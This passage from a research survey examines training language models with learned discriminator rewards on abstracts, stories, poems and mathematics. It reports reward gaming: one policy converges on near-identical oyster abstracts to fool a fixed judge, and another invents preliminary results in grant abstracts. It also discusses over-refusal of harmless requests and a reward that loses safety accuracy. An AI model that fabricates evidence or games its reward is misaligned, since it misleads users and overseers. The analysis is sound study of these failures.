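Bou and colleagues first tested open-ended writing with 5,000 biomedical abstracts as references. They gave the policy, Qwen3-8B, the same prompt every time, which asked for a plausible research abstract without specifying a title or field. They trained one version of the policy against a discriminator that was trained alongside it, and another against a fixed language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku compared each generated abstract with a real one, and the policy received a reward of 1 if Haiku picked the generated abstract as the real one and 0 otherwise. Haiku's prompt included the information that the real abstracts were medical and biomedical.

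The policy trained against Haiku earned more and more reward while its abstracts became more alike. By the end, 125 of 128 were about microplastics in Pacific oysters, a topic in ecotoxicology rather than biomedicine. Their wording varied, but the two that Bou and colleagues print in full both earned the full reward and describe a 28-day experiment on oysters with a mean shell length of 57.2 mm. With the co-trained discriminator, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical, and their semantic diversity fell at first and then returned to about its starting level.

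Haiku could recognise an abstract's field, and Bou and colleagues used it with a different prompt to measure how many abstracts were biomedical. But as a source of reward, it had to pick the real abstract from a pair, and an abstract from the wrong field can still look real. It also judged each pair separately, so it couldn't detect that the policy kept producing nearly the same study. A co-trained discriminator learns from such repetition. If 98% of the policy's abstracts and 0.1% of the references were about oysters, an ideal discriminator would score an oyster abstract at about 0.001.

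The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of co-training, because Haiku had never trained on the references. A discriminator trained on the references and then frozen would probably have learned the field too. The measures also cover only topic and variety, not whether the abstracts describe sound research.

### Grant abstracts and invented results

The second experiment used abstracts of grants funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The policy, Qwen3-32B, wrote each abstract from the proposal's title alone. The discriminator was much larger, with 235 billion parameters. To keep the reward steady, Bou and colleagues computed it with a slowly updated copy of the discriminator and included the policy's earlier outputs among the discriminator's negative examples.

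Evaluators saw a title with two abstracts, one real and one generated, and had to identify the generated one. The human evaluators all had a PhD in a biomedical field or were studying for one. The other evaluators were five language models, and Bou and colleagues averaged the rates at which the generated abstracts fooled them.

| Writer | Fooling rate, people | Fooling rate, language models |
|---|---|---|
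| Qwen3-32B before training | 44% | At most 4% |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

The improvement with human evaluators is uncertain. The 55% figure has a margin of error of 9 points, which suggests about 120 comparisons. If the figure before training comes from a similar number of comparisons, the 11-point rise could be due to chance. The rise with language model evaluators is much too large to be due to chance. But abstracts indistinguishable from real ones would fool any evaluator half the time, so 35% means that language models can still detect differences between the generated abstracts and real ones.

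The other rows are a reason not to treat the fooling rate as a measure of quality. Before any training, Qwen3-32B had a higher fooling rate on grant abstracts than three of the strongest commercial models. It seems more likely that those models have a recognisable style, or that their abstracts are more polished than those of working scientists, than that they write worse abstracts. The evaluators were also not asked which proposal they would fund.

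The references don't isolate what NIH reviewers value either. They are all funded proposals, but the discriminator compares them only with policy outputs, not with rejected proposals. The policy can therefore earn as much reward for following conventions that every applicant follows as for reproducing the strengths that won the funding.

After reading a subset of the outputs, Bou and colleagues reported that the policy's later abstracts had more coherent arguments, with hypotheses based on "purported preliminary findings" and experiments designed to test them. One abstract, about acute kidney injury, reports that the applicants' nanomedicine worked better in mice than the most advanced drug in development. Another reports that the applicants had identified a gene, Zfp335, that young blood stem cells need. Both abstracts fooled all five language models and most of the human evaluators. The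 real kidney injury abstract also reports a preliminary result in mice, but the real stem cell abstract reports none and only proposes to search for such genes, so the generated version claims more evidence than the original.

In a real proposal, a sentence about preliminary data is valuable because somebody did the experiment. The discriminator receives only the title and abstract, so it can't check whether the experiment happened. Suppose that 70% of real abstracts and 20% of the policy's report preliminary results, and that the two sources are otherwise alike. Including a result, true or invented, would then multiply an ideal discriminator's odds that the abstract is real by about nine, compared with omitting it. The policy had no results to report, so it could earn this reward only by inventing them.

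This is harmless if the goal is to produce realistic examples, but not if the goal is to help scientists write honest proposals. Bou and colleagues suggest giving both the policy and the discriminator real results. Both need them. If only the policy had the results, the discriminator couldn't tell an accurate claim from an invented one. With the results, an ideal discriminator would give a very low score to claims that don't match them, provided real applicants rarely make such claims.

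That would make part of the problem a checking task, which discriminators handled well in arithmetic but not in bug fixing. It would also need a new dataset, since the current one contains only titles and abstracts. And if applicants tend to exaggerate their results, the policy would learn to exaggerate as much as they do.

### Stories with a better win rate

Damani and colleagues studied short stories, using 25,000 highly rated responses to writing prompts on Reddit as demonstrations. The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after SFT. They kept their discriminator but, because a story can't be verified, replaced the verifier with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which compared each policy story with a human one. The policy received no reward if its story lost.

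A stronger model, GPT-5.5, then judged the stories using a different prompt. Training with the combined reward raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on Gemini's verdicts alone gave a slightly higher win rate but made the stories much less varied. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods.

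To measure such differences, Damani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 200 stories from each source on 15 features, including genre, pacing and type of ending. For each feature, they calculated the total variation distance between the policy's stories and human ones, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in how often each label occurs. For tone, the difference in how often stories were ominous was enough to put the policy trained on Gemini's verdicts at least 0.4 away from human writing. Averaged over all features, the combined reward brought the policy closer to human writing and kept its stories more varied. Penalising the policy more heavily for moving away from the SFT model worked less well, as even the strongest penalty they tried left the stories less human-like than the combined reward did.

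Averaging each feature separately can hide differences in how features combine. If people wrote ominous horror and lighthearted comedy in equal numbers, a policy that wrote only lighthearted horror and ominous comedy could exactly match how often each tone and each genre appears in the human writing.

When trained on the discriminator's score alone, the policy stayed close to the human distribution, but its win rate improved only marginally. Most of the gain in win rate therefore seems to have come from Gemini's verdicts, while the discriminator mainly kept the stories from becoming uniform. The two rewards played the same roles in bug fixing, where tests were used instead of Gemini.

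These estimates of quality are also only as reliable as the models that judged the stories. In tests for *LitBench* (2025), a benchmark of 2,500 comparisons between human-written stories, small and open-source models failed to judge creative writing accurately, though some leading proprietary models did about as well as models trained for the task. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that two leading models were biased towards machine-written text. They preferred machine-written replacements to the original sections of good scientific papers in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. If GPT-5.5 has a similar bias when it judges fiction, the 22% figure overstates how well the machine-written stories compare with the human ones. Even at face value, it means that GPT-5.5 preferred the human story 78% of the time.

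### Poems without a verifier

Cai and colleagues had more success with a discriminator alone. They trained on about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation. GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each poem and also judged the results. Their 7B policy won 25.0% of comparisons with the human poems, versus 5.9% after SFT and 1.2% with no training.

The results may differ from those of the story experiment because the discriminator here reasons about each pair of poems and can draw on whatever literary judgement the language model already has. This explanation is only a guess, since the two experiments also used different policies, texts and judges.

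The poetry discriminator doesn't seem to have learned a stable standard of quality. The rewards oscillated during training, and Cai and colleagues note that the discriminator may favor very different answers at different stages. Using its rankings to select poems in a knockout tournament, a method that had helped on mathematics, raised the 3B policy's win rate from 17.2% to 21.9% but left the 7B policy's unchanged at 25.0%. This suggests that a discriminator can help train a policy to write better poems without being able to identify the best of them, unless the 7B policy's poems were too similar for the choice to matter.

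### Better stories with less human sentences

A method from Li and colleagues shows how far the win rate and feature matching can diverge. It replaces the discriminator's hidden criteria with written ones. One language model writes a rubric for each task, and a second repeatedly revises the instructions for writing rubrics so that expert human text outscores the policy's text by as much as possible. The second model is instructed to widen the gap through genuine quality and not "superficial tells". The policy then trains on the rubric scores. Li and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, although in their main experiments they revise the rubrics only between training runs.

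They applied it with Qwen3.5-27B to the task of continuing stories by authors such as Pulitzer and Nobel Prize winners. The rubric scores below are scaled so that the human text gets 10.

| | Human | Before training | Rubric reward | Rubric and style reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
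| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |

In a small blind test, Li and colleagues judged the continuations themselves and preferred the trained policy's to the untrained one's in 19 of 20 cases. But the trained policy wrote much longer sentences and fewer paragraphs than the human authors did. When the researchers added a reward for matching such statistics, computed by a short program, most of these differences shrank and the rubric score stayed the same. The rubric didn't account for these differences, so the policy could score equally well with or without them.

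Optimising for a rubric can also worsen qualities that the rubric leaves out. In a separate experiment on sections of scientific papers, one round of training raised the policy's score on the first set of rubrics to 11.0, above the human level. Its score on a second set, which it had not trained on, fell from 10.4 to 7.0. A second round of training that included both sets reversed the decline.

Li and colleagues also sorted human-written papers by writing quality and compared each group with GPT-5.6's versions. Under the learned rubrics, the human versions scored higher by 1.39 points in the best-written group, 0.95 in the middle group and 0.37 in the worst. If the rubrics detected only human authorship, the gap would have been about the same in all three groups, so they seem to track quality to some extent. The same check would be useful for discriminators, but nobody has reported it for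 the grant or story discriminators.

### Designers choose what the discriminator sees

In the main story experiment, the discriminator read only descriptions of the stories, which Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote under five headings, with at most three sentences per heading. When Damani and colleagues gave it the full text, the discriminator relied heavily on story length. Training was less stable than with descriptions, with the policy's stories swinging between long and short, and the policy won fewer of Gemini's comparisons.

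A discriminator that reads full text can still produce a useful reward. The grant discriminator did so with whole abstracts, perhaps because abstracts vary less in length than stories or because that discriminator was much larger. But where an easy cue exists, designers can keep it out of the input, as in the PARED runs that excluded length.

Besides removing cues, the descriptions assess the story's quality. The prompt for writing them asks about plot holes, contradictions, structure, repetition, and whether the story is original or clichéd. The discriminator therefore receives something close to a review, and only has to learn which kinds of review human stories tend to get. Damani and colleagues openly describe the choice of input as a way to build in knowledge of the task.

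One could reasonably still call the result recovery. In the prompt, designers ask about tone but don't specify which tones people prefer. The discriminator could learn only from the demonstrations that about one human story in ten is ominous. Every method of learning from behaviour needs some assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued, and a list of questions is much easier to write than a reward function that specifies the right amount of ominousness.

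The case against is that questions about quality, unlike those about tone, nearly reveal their answers. Anyone who asks about plot holes already knows that good stories have few of them. Like PARED's features, the description also leaves out whatever the designers didn't ask about, such as whether a passage is copied from a published book. Gemini also judged which story was better, so the discriminator wasn't the only source of quality judgements.

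The evidence suggests that the discriminator reward recovered tone and similar features, but not that it recovered quality. The discriminator kept the policy's style close to that of the human stories on features the designers had chosen. On its own, it barely improved the win rate, even though its input included opinions about coherence and originality. Those opinions may have been unreliable, or they may have distinguished human stories from the policy's less clearly than tone and style did.

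Changing only the demonstrations would separate the two sources of intent. Damani and colleagues could train on badly rated Reddit stories, keep the same description prompt and verdicts from Gemini, and still compare the policy's stories with the well-rated ones. If the policy's stories improved just as much, their quality must come from the prompt and the verdicts. If they came out worse, the policy had learned something about quality from the original demonstrations.

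## Can a learned reward be reused on other tasks, models and uses?

A learned reward can often pick out the better responses, even when a different model wrote them or the questions come from another subject. There is much less evidence that it can train a new language model from scratch. Two studies from 2026 report success, but in both the new policy started from the same base model as the original policy. The rewards that work best for reasoning depend on correctness labels, not on demonstrations alone.

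### Why some kinds of reuse are harder

The easiest way to reuse a saved discriminator is to rank finished responses, for example by sampling sixteen from a policy and keeping the one with the highest score. The reward then only has to be accurate on text that the policy already writes. A response that the policy gives with probability p appears among sixteen samples with probability at most 16p, so selection can make it at most sixteen times as common. A bizarre response that turns up once in a million samples therefore stays very rare, however highly the discriminator scores it.

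Locating an error within a response is harder, because each step's score has to reflect whether that step is correct. Demonstrations don't determine where in a response a penalty falls, so a reward could rank whole solutions perfectly and still penalize the wrong step.

The hardest kind of reuse is to freeze the reward and train a new policy on it from scratch. Training has no sixteenfold limit on how much more likely a response can become, so it can turn a one-in-a-million response into the usual one. In one failure, a policy trained on PARED's frozen rewards wrote responses nearly three times as long as the demonstrations. A new policy also starts with basic mistakes that a co-trained discriminator may not have seen for thousands of updates.

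### One discriminator, several uses

Fanconi and colleagues designed their method, R-AIRL, to learn a reusable reward. It labels policy solutions positive if they agree with the expert's final answer and negative otherwise, then adds expert solutions with deliberate errors to the negatives. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with human-written solutions, a program changes arithmetic signs, shifts numbers slightly, or swaps the final answer with an earlier figure. For MedReason, which contains medical exam questions, and MMLU-Pro, which has ten-option questions from many subjects, ChatGPT writes a plausible argument for each wrong option. The positives and negatives therefore both include expert and policy text, so authorship is a poor cue for telling them apart.

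The discriminator can score only the last token, every fifteenth token, or every token. The table compares the accuracy (%) of policies trained on each version with that of SFT and reinforcement learning with a verifier.

| Task and model | SFT | Last token | Every 15th token | Every token | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
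| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| MedReason, Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

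R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of the nine settings when the best of its three versions is used for each setting. The version that scores only the last token wins in the same seven, so the count doesn't depend on choosing the best version after seeing the results. Only the gains on GSM8K are large. The other four gains are at most 2.5 points, and each score has a margin of error of about 2 points.

The GSM8K gains may also be partly due to a weak baseline. All three models were already instruction-tuned, and SFT on human-written solutions could have made them worse at arithmetic. The comparison doesn't include the models' scores before SFT, which would show whether it did.

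Scoring every token was the least reliable option. On GSM8K, it gave Qwen2.5-7B less than half the accuracy that last-token scores did. On MMLU-Pro, the learned reward rose during training without a lasting improvement in accuracy. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator misjudging individual tokens, which makes the policy's reward noisy. Averaging the token scores could add to the problem, because the shaping terms then no longer cancel.

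### Ranking answers

The same discriminators did better at ranking answers. Fanconi and colleagues sampled sixteen answers per question from each trained policy, and choosing the one with the highest reward beat a random choice in 26 of 27 settings. The median gain was 2.5 percentage points. The largest, 17.4 points, came from the every-token discriminator that had trained Qwen2.5-7B badly on GSM8K. A reward can apparently help rank a policy's answers even when it is too unreliable to train on.

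A random choice is a weak baseline, however. On answers from the SFT models to GSM8K and MMLU-Pro questions, picking the most common of the sixteen answers beat picking the highest-reward answer in 13 of 18 comparisons. Such voting needs no reward. Weighting the votes by reward beat plain voting in 15 of the 18, but added only about 0.8 points on average. The reward was most useful with few samples. With two answers per question, voting improved GSM8K accuracy by at most 0.3 points, while using the reward improved it by 2.3 to 6.4 points.

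In a test of transfer between models, discriminators built on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B ranked answers from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy improved in all 18 combinations of discriminator and test set, by 1.9 to 13.0 points. In 12 of these combinations, the discriminator had also trained on a different dataset from the one tested. Four of those 12 gains may be copying errors, because the medical discriminators' gains on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro are identical to those of the discriminators trained on those datasets. The other eight range from 3.0 to 10.1 points.

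Discriminators trained on school arithmetic helped more on MMLU-Pro than those trained on MMLU-Pro itself, so the transfer is unlikely to come from subject knowledge. It could come from a general ability to recognize sound reasoning, which the underlying language model already had in part, or from something simpler, such as checking whether the response ends cleanly in the required format. Ranking the same answers with the underlying models, without any discriminator training, would show how much the demonstrations added.

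### Is answer agreement a verifier by another name?

Fanconi and colleagues describe their labels as verifier-free. The obvious objection is that whenever the expert is right, comparing a final number with the expert's answer is the same as comparing it with the known answer, which is what a GSM8K verifier does. The only difference is that R-AIRL uses the result to label the discriminator's training examples instead of rewarding the policy directly.

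One of their own experiments largely supports the objection. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K with a plain split between expert and policy solutions, then added answer agreement, then the deliberate errors one type at a time. The third column gives the probability that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one (50% by chance).

| Discriminator's training data | Policy accuracy | Correct answer scores higher | Gain from ranking |
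|---|---|---|---|
| Expert against policy | 31% | 62% | 4 points |
| With answer agreement | 56% | 77% | 8 points |
| Also with altered numbers | 58% | 78% | 10 points |
| Also with swapped numbers | 56% | 84% | 15 points |
| Also with altered signs | 56% | 85% | 18 points |

Nearly all of the policy's improvement came from answer agreement. The deliberate errors made the discriminator much better at ranking but barely changed the policy's accuracy. When the discriminator was trained with only the source as a label, its scores were only weakly related to correctness. Bou and colleagues got much better results from source labels on arithmetic, perhaps because their discriminator received only the final answer, while R-AIRL's receives the whole solution.

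The verifier also beat every version of R-AIRL in all nine settings. If the demonstrations have answers that a program can compare, there is little reason to train the policy through a discriminator. The discriminator becomes useful later, for ranking solutions to new questions that have no reference answer, because it has learned to predict which solutions would agree with one. This reuse depends on having had correctness labels, and it wouldn't extend to stories or grant abstracts, where two good responses need not agree on anything.

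### Scoring steps during a search

Jin and colleagues' method, AIRL-S, uses correctness labels more explicitly. It trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 160,000 mathematics and coding questions, and the policy's objective gives equal weight to a learned step reward and a verifier's reward. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose from 48.9% to 57.5%.

Training with both rewards led to 80.2% accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 76.6% for the verifier's reward alone and 79.4% for the step reward alone. The reference solutions for the step reward were chosen using correctness labels, so its result doesn't show that a step reward can work without such labels.

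Jin and colleagues then reused the step reward to guide searches with other models. In the simplest search, a model writes 64 solutions, and each solution's score is the reward of its weakest step. Adding the scores of solutions with the same answer then combines ranking with voting. Across four models, this search averaged 2.4 and 1.4 points higher than the same search with each of two existing step-level reward models.

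One test used the AIRL-S reward to guide search with a Mistral model much weaker than the policy AIRL-S had trained. The model's accuracy on MATH500 was 28.6% with a single attempt and 46.6% with the AIRL-S reward. But the best competing reward model reached 44.2%, so most of the improvement came from searching with any reasonable reward. On AMC, a set of 83 competition questions, AIRL-S beat the best competitor by 1.1 points, or about one question.

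The reward also transferred to Monte Carlo tree search, a different kind of search in which a model explores several partial solutions and spends more effort on the ones with promising scores. With the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4, the AIRL-S reward beat the best competing reward on all three benchmarks, by about one question out of 30, two out of 83 and five out of 500. The first two differences are very small. None of these experiments trained a new policy on the frozen reward.

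### Ranking without correctness labels

An earlier method was designed to avoid source cues without correctness labels. In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) trained much smaller models on demonstrations from GPT-4. They expected that a discriminator would rely on verbal habits that distinguish GPT-4 from a small model, such as its choice of verbs, instead of on what makes a response helpful, so they used the small model's outputs after SFT as positive examples and its outputs before SFT as negatives.

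An ideal discriminator's logit is log(π_SFT/π_0), where π_0 is the model before SFT and π_SFT is the model after it. This reward measures how much SFT increased a response's probability, so it can't include anything about the demonstrations that SFT failed to learn. The two models' probabilities also give this ratio directly, so training a discriminator makes sense only if it generalises better than the exact ratio, for instance by ignoring small changes in probability unrelated to quality.

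Sun and van der Schaar found that, when used to rank responses, this reward chose better ones than rewards trained with GPT-4's demonstrations as positives. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the chosen responses to ordinary SFT responses in 93% of comparisons, about the same as the 94% for a reward model trained on preference labels. On harmlessness prompts, the responses chosen by this reward beat SFT responses in 68% of comparisons, and those chosen by the preference-trained model did so in 49%, with many of the remaining comparisons tied. GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations, so its judgments may favour responses that resemble its own.

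In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept the demonstrations as positive examples and alternated between training the reward and the policy. They tested the reward on RewardBench, a public benchmark of response pairs in which one response is better. The table shows how often the reward scored the better response higher.

| Category | Starting model | After two rounds |
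|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37.3% | 79.6% |
| Difficult chat | 50.1% | 62.7% |
| Reasoning | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Safety | 62.2% | 48.9% |
| Average | 55.9% | 69.8% |

The reward improved in three categories without any preference labels, but its safety accuracy fell to about chance. The demonstrations came from UltraChat, a dataset of dialogues. If those dialogues seldom contain refusals, the reward was trained on few examples where refusing is better, and it may score any full answer above a refusal. A designer who looked only at the average would miss this failure, which could matter a great deal to someone reusing the reward in a public chatbot.

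### Locating mistakes

Fanconi and colleagues tested whether R-AIRL's rewards can locate mistakes. They changed one number or arithmetic sign in each of a set of correct GSM8K solutions, then looked for the point where the reward fell most sharply. They counted a success if this point was within seven tokens of the change. A Llama discriminator that scored every fifteenth token had the highest success rate, 86.1%.

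That figure is only modest evidence because chance alone would give about 56%. The solutions are short, and scores given only once every fifteen tokens leave few places for the drop to occur. The evidence is stronger on a stricter measure, where a Llama discriminator that scored every token came within one token of the change 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. Scoring every token was therefore the most precise way to find errors, although it was the least reliable for training.

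The test's main weakness is that the discriminators had trained on almost the same kinds of artificial error. The inserted errors also left the final answer intact, so a changed number could clash with the correct calculations around it. When a language model makes a natural mistake, it usually carries the wrong number forward, so the later steps may be consistent with it. Fanconi and colleagues show some examples in which the reward falls at a natural mistake, but they measured success rates only for artificial ones. Solutions in which people have marked the first natural mistake would make a better test.

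### Training a new policy on a frozen reward

In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the most demanding kind of reuse on mathematics. Their method learns a score for each token, and they prove that its objective is equivalent to training the structured discriminator of Finn and colleagues, which keeps the policy's own probabilities separate from the learned reward. The demonstrations were Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions to 7,000 mathematics problems, four per problem.

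After training this reward alongside a policy, they froze it and used it to train a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH, a dataset of competition problems. The new policy received no reward for correct answers. It improved substantially on three benchmarks and did about as well as a policy trained with a verifier, though the paper shows this only in a chart.

The frozen reward also helped on problems the base model couldn't solve, where a verifier gives almost no signal at first. The frozen reward led to measurable progress much earlier and to higher accuracy.

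This is stronger evidence than any ranking test, but the conditions were favourable. The reward model and the new policy both started from Qwen3-4B-Base, and both training sets covered mathematics. Wu and colleagues present the reward as learned from expert solutions alone, but correctness labels also shaped it. Their algorithm checks every policy solution, uses only the failed ones as negatives and treats correct ones as further expert data. A control with random rewards would help here too.

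The other 2026 study, *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues), used demonstrations from a model whose true training reward the researchers knew, which leaves unusually little doubt about what the reward should have been. Others had already tried to extract rewards from language models. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2024) used inverse reinforcement learning, and Joselowitz and colleagues (2024) worked on reconstructing training rewards.

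They started with a version of Llama-2-7B, π_0, and trained it on an existing reward model R, with a penalty of weight β for moving away from π_0. In theory, the resulting policy π_E is

π_E(y|x) = π_0(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms gives R = β log(π_E/π_0) + β log Z(x). A discriminator that separates responses of π_E from those of π_0 estimates this log ratio, so it should recover R up to a scale and a constant for each prompt. The assumption about how demonstrators choose their responses is doubtful for people, but it is approximately true here by design.

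The discriminator learned to pick π_E's response out of a set of five. Beigi and colleagues repeated the experiment with five reward models, and the rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They then trained a new policy from π_0 on each recovered reward. GPT-4 chose the new policy's responses over those of π_E in 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

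The next table compares ways of reproducing π_E. The last column is the share of π_E's improvement over π_0 that each method achieved.

| Policy | True reward | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| π_0 | 2.15 | 0% |
| SFT on π_E's responses | 3.78 | 68% |
| New policy trained on the recovered reward | 4.41 | 94% |
| DPO, preferring π_E's responses to π_0's | 4.52 | 99% |
| π_E | 4.55 | 100% |

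The recovered reward worked much better than copying responses and nearly as well as DPO. The paper's text reports a recovered share of 96–99%, slightly higher than these averages imply. Unlike PARED's frozen rewards, the recovered reward remained useful throughout a full training run. One likely reason is that the discriminator's negatives came from π_0, where the new policy also started. Another is that the new policy trained with the same settings as π_E, including the penalty for moving away from π_0. A policy with a weaker penalty might have found and exploited errors in the reward that this one never reached.

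The experiment shows that a discriminator can recover a training reward, but that reward does not always match what the designers intended. If the original reward model favoured padding, an accurate reconstruction would favour it too. Beigi and colleagues therefore inspect the recovered reward for unwanted preferences. They break each score into contributions from many features, then look for those that contribute unusually much to known bad responses. In one case, 22 features matched habits such as repetition, needless caveats and padding with lists.

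Designers can then subtract the unwanted features from the reward and train the policy further. For a model that was too cautious, this reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while appropriate refusals rose slightly. The repair requires perhaps 100 to 500 labelled examples of the bad behaviour, so designers have to know which behaviour they want to correct. Even so, a policy trained by SFT or DPO doesn't allow this kind of reward editing.

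Neither study trained a different base model on the frozen reward or learned from human demonstrations without correctness labels. The hardest reuse test, training a new base model on a reward learned only from people's writing, therefore remains open.

### Evidence from control tasks

Control researchers have trained new policies on frozen rewards more often, with mixed results. A policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to make a disabled four-legged robot crawl, but GAIL's reward performed worst in Villin and colleagues' experiments. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) reports a better result for GAIL. Its rewards were learned from ships' routes through the Arctic, then frozen and used to train new agents, which were tested on destinations held out from training. Agents trained on GAIL's reward reached the destination in 61.7% of episodes, compared with 59.1% for AIRL's reward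 and 8.9% for random movement.

GAIL's training rarely reaches the point where the discriminator scores everything the same, so a saved discriminator can still contain useful information. How much it contains may depend on when training stopped, which could explain why GAIL's result had a margin of 10.6 points, compared with 1.1 for AIRL.

The shipping study also found that a policy and the reward trained with it can differ greatly in quality. With a third method, the policy trained alongside the reward reached the destination only 4.2% of the time, while a new agent trained on the frozen reward reached it 59.2% of the time. Another method's reward fitted the demonstrated routes best, so a designer choosing by fit would have picked it, but new agents trained on it averaged only 35.0% and varied widely between runs.

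A reward can also be hard to learn from even when it favours the right behaviour. *GRACE* (2025) replaces the discriminator with a reward program written by a language model, then trains new agents on that reward in a simple simulated world. Some agents failed to learn the task until the language model added shaping terms that rewarded partial progress.

Even in control, researchers sometimes use an easier test than training a new policy on the recovered reward. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) trains new policies on its recovered rewards in a maze and a simulated kitchen, but for more complex tasks, such as turning a pen with a robotic hand, it only checks whether the reward can separate good attempts from bad ones. R-AIRL's every-token reward passed a similar test on GSM8K, ranking answers well above chance, but a policy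 trained on it got most of the questions wrong.
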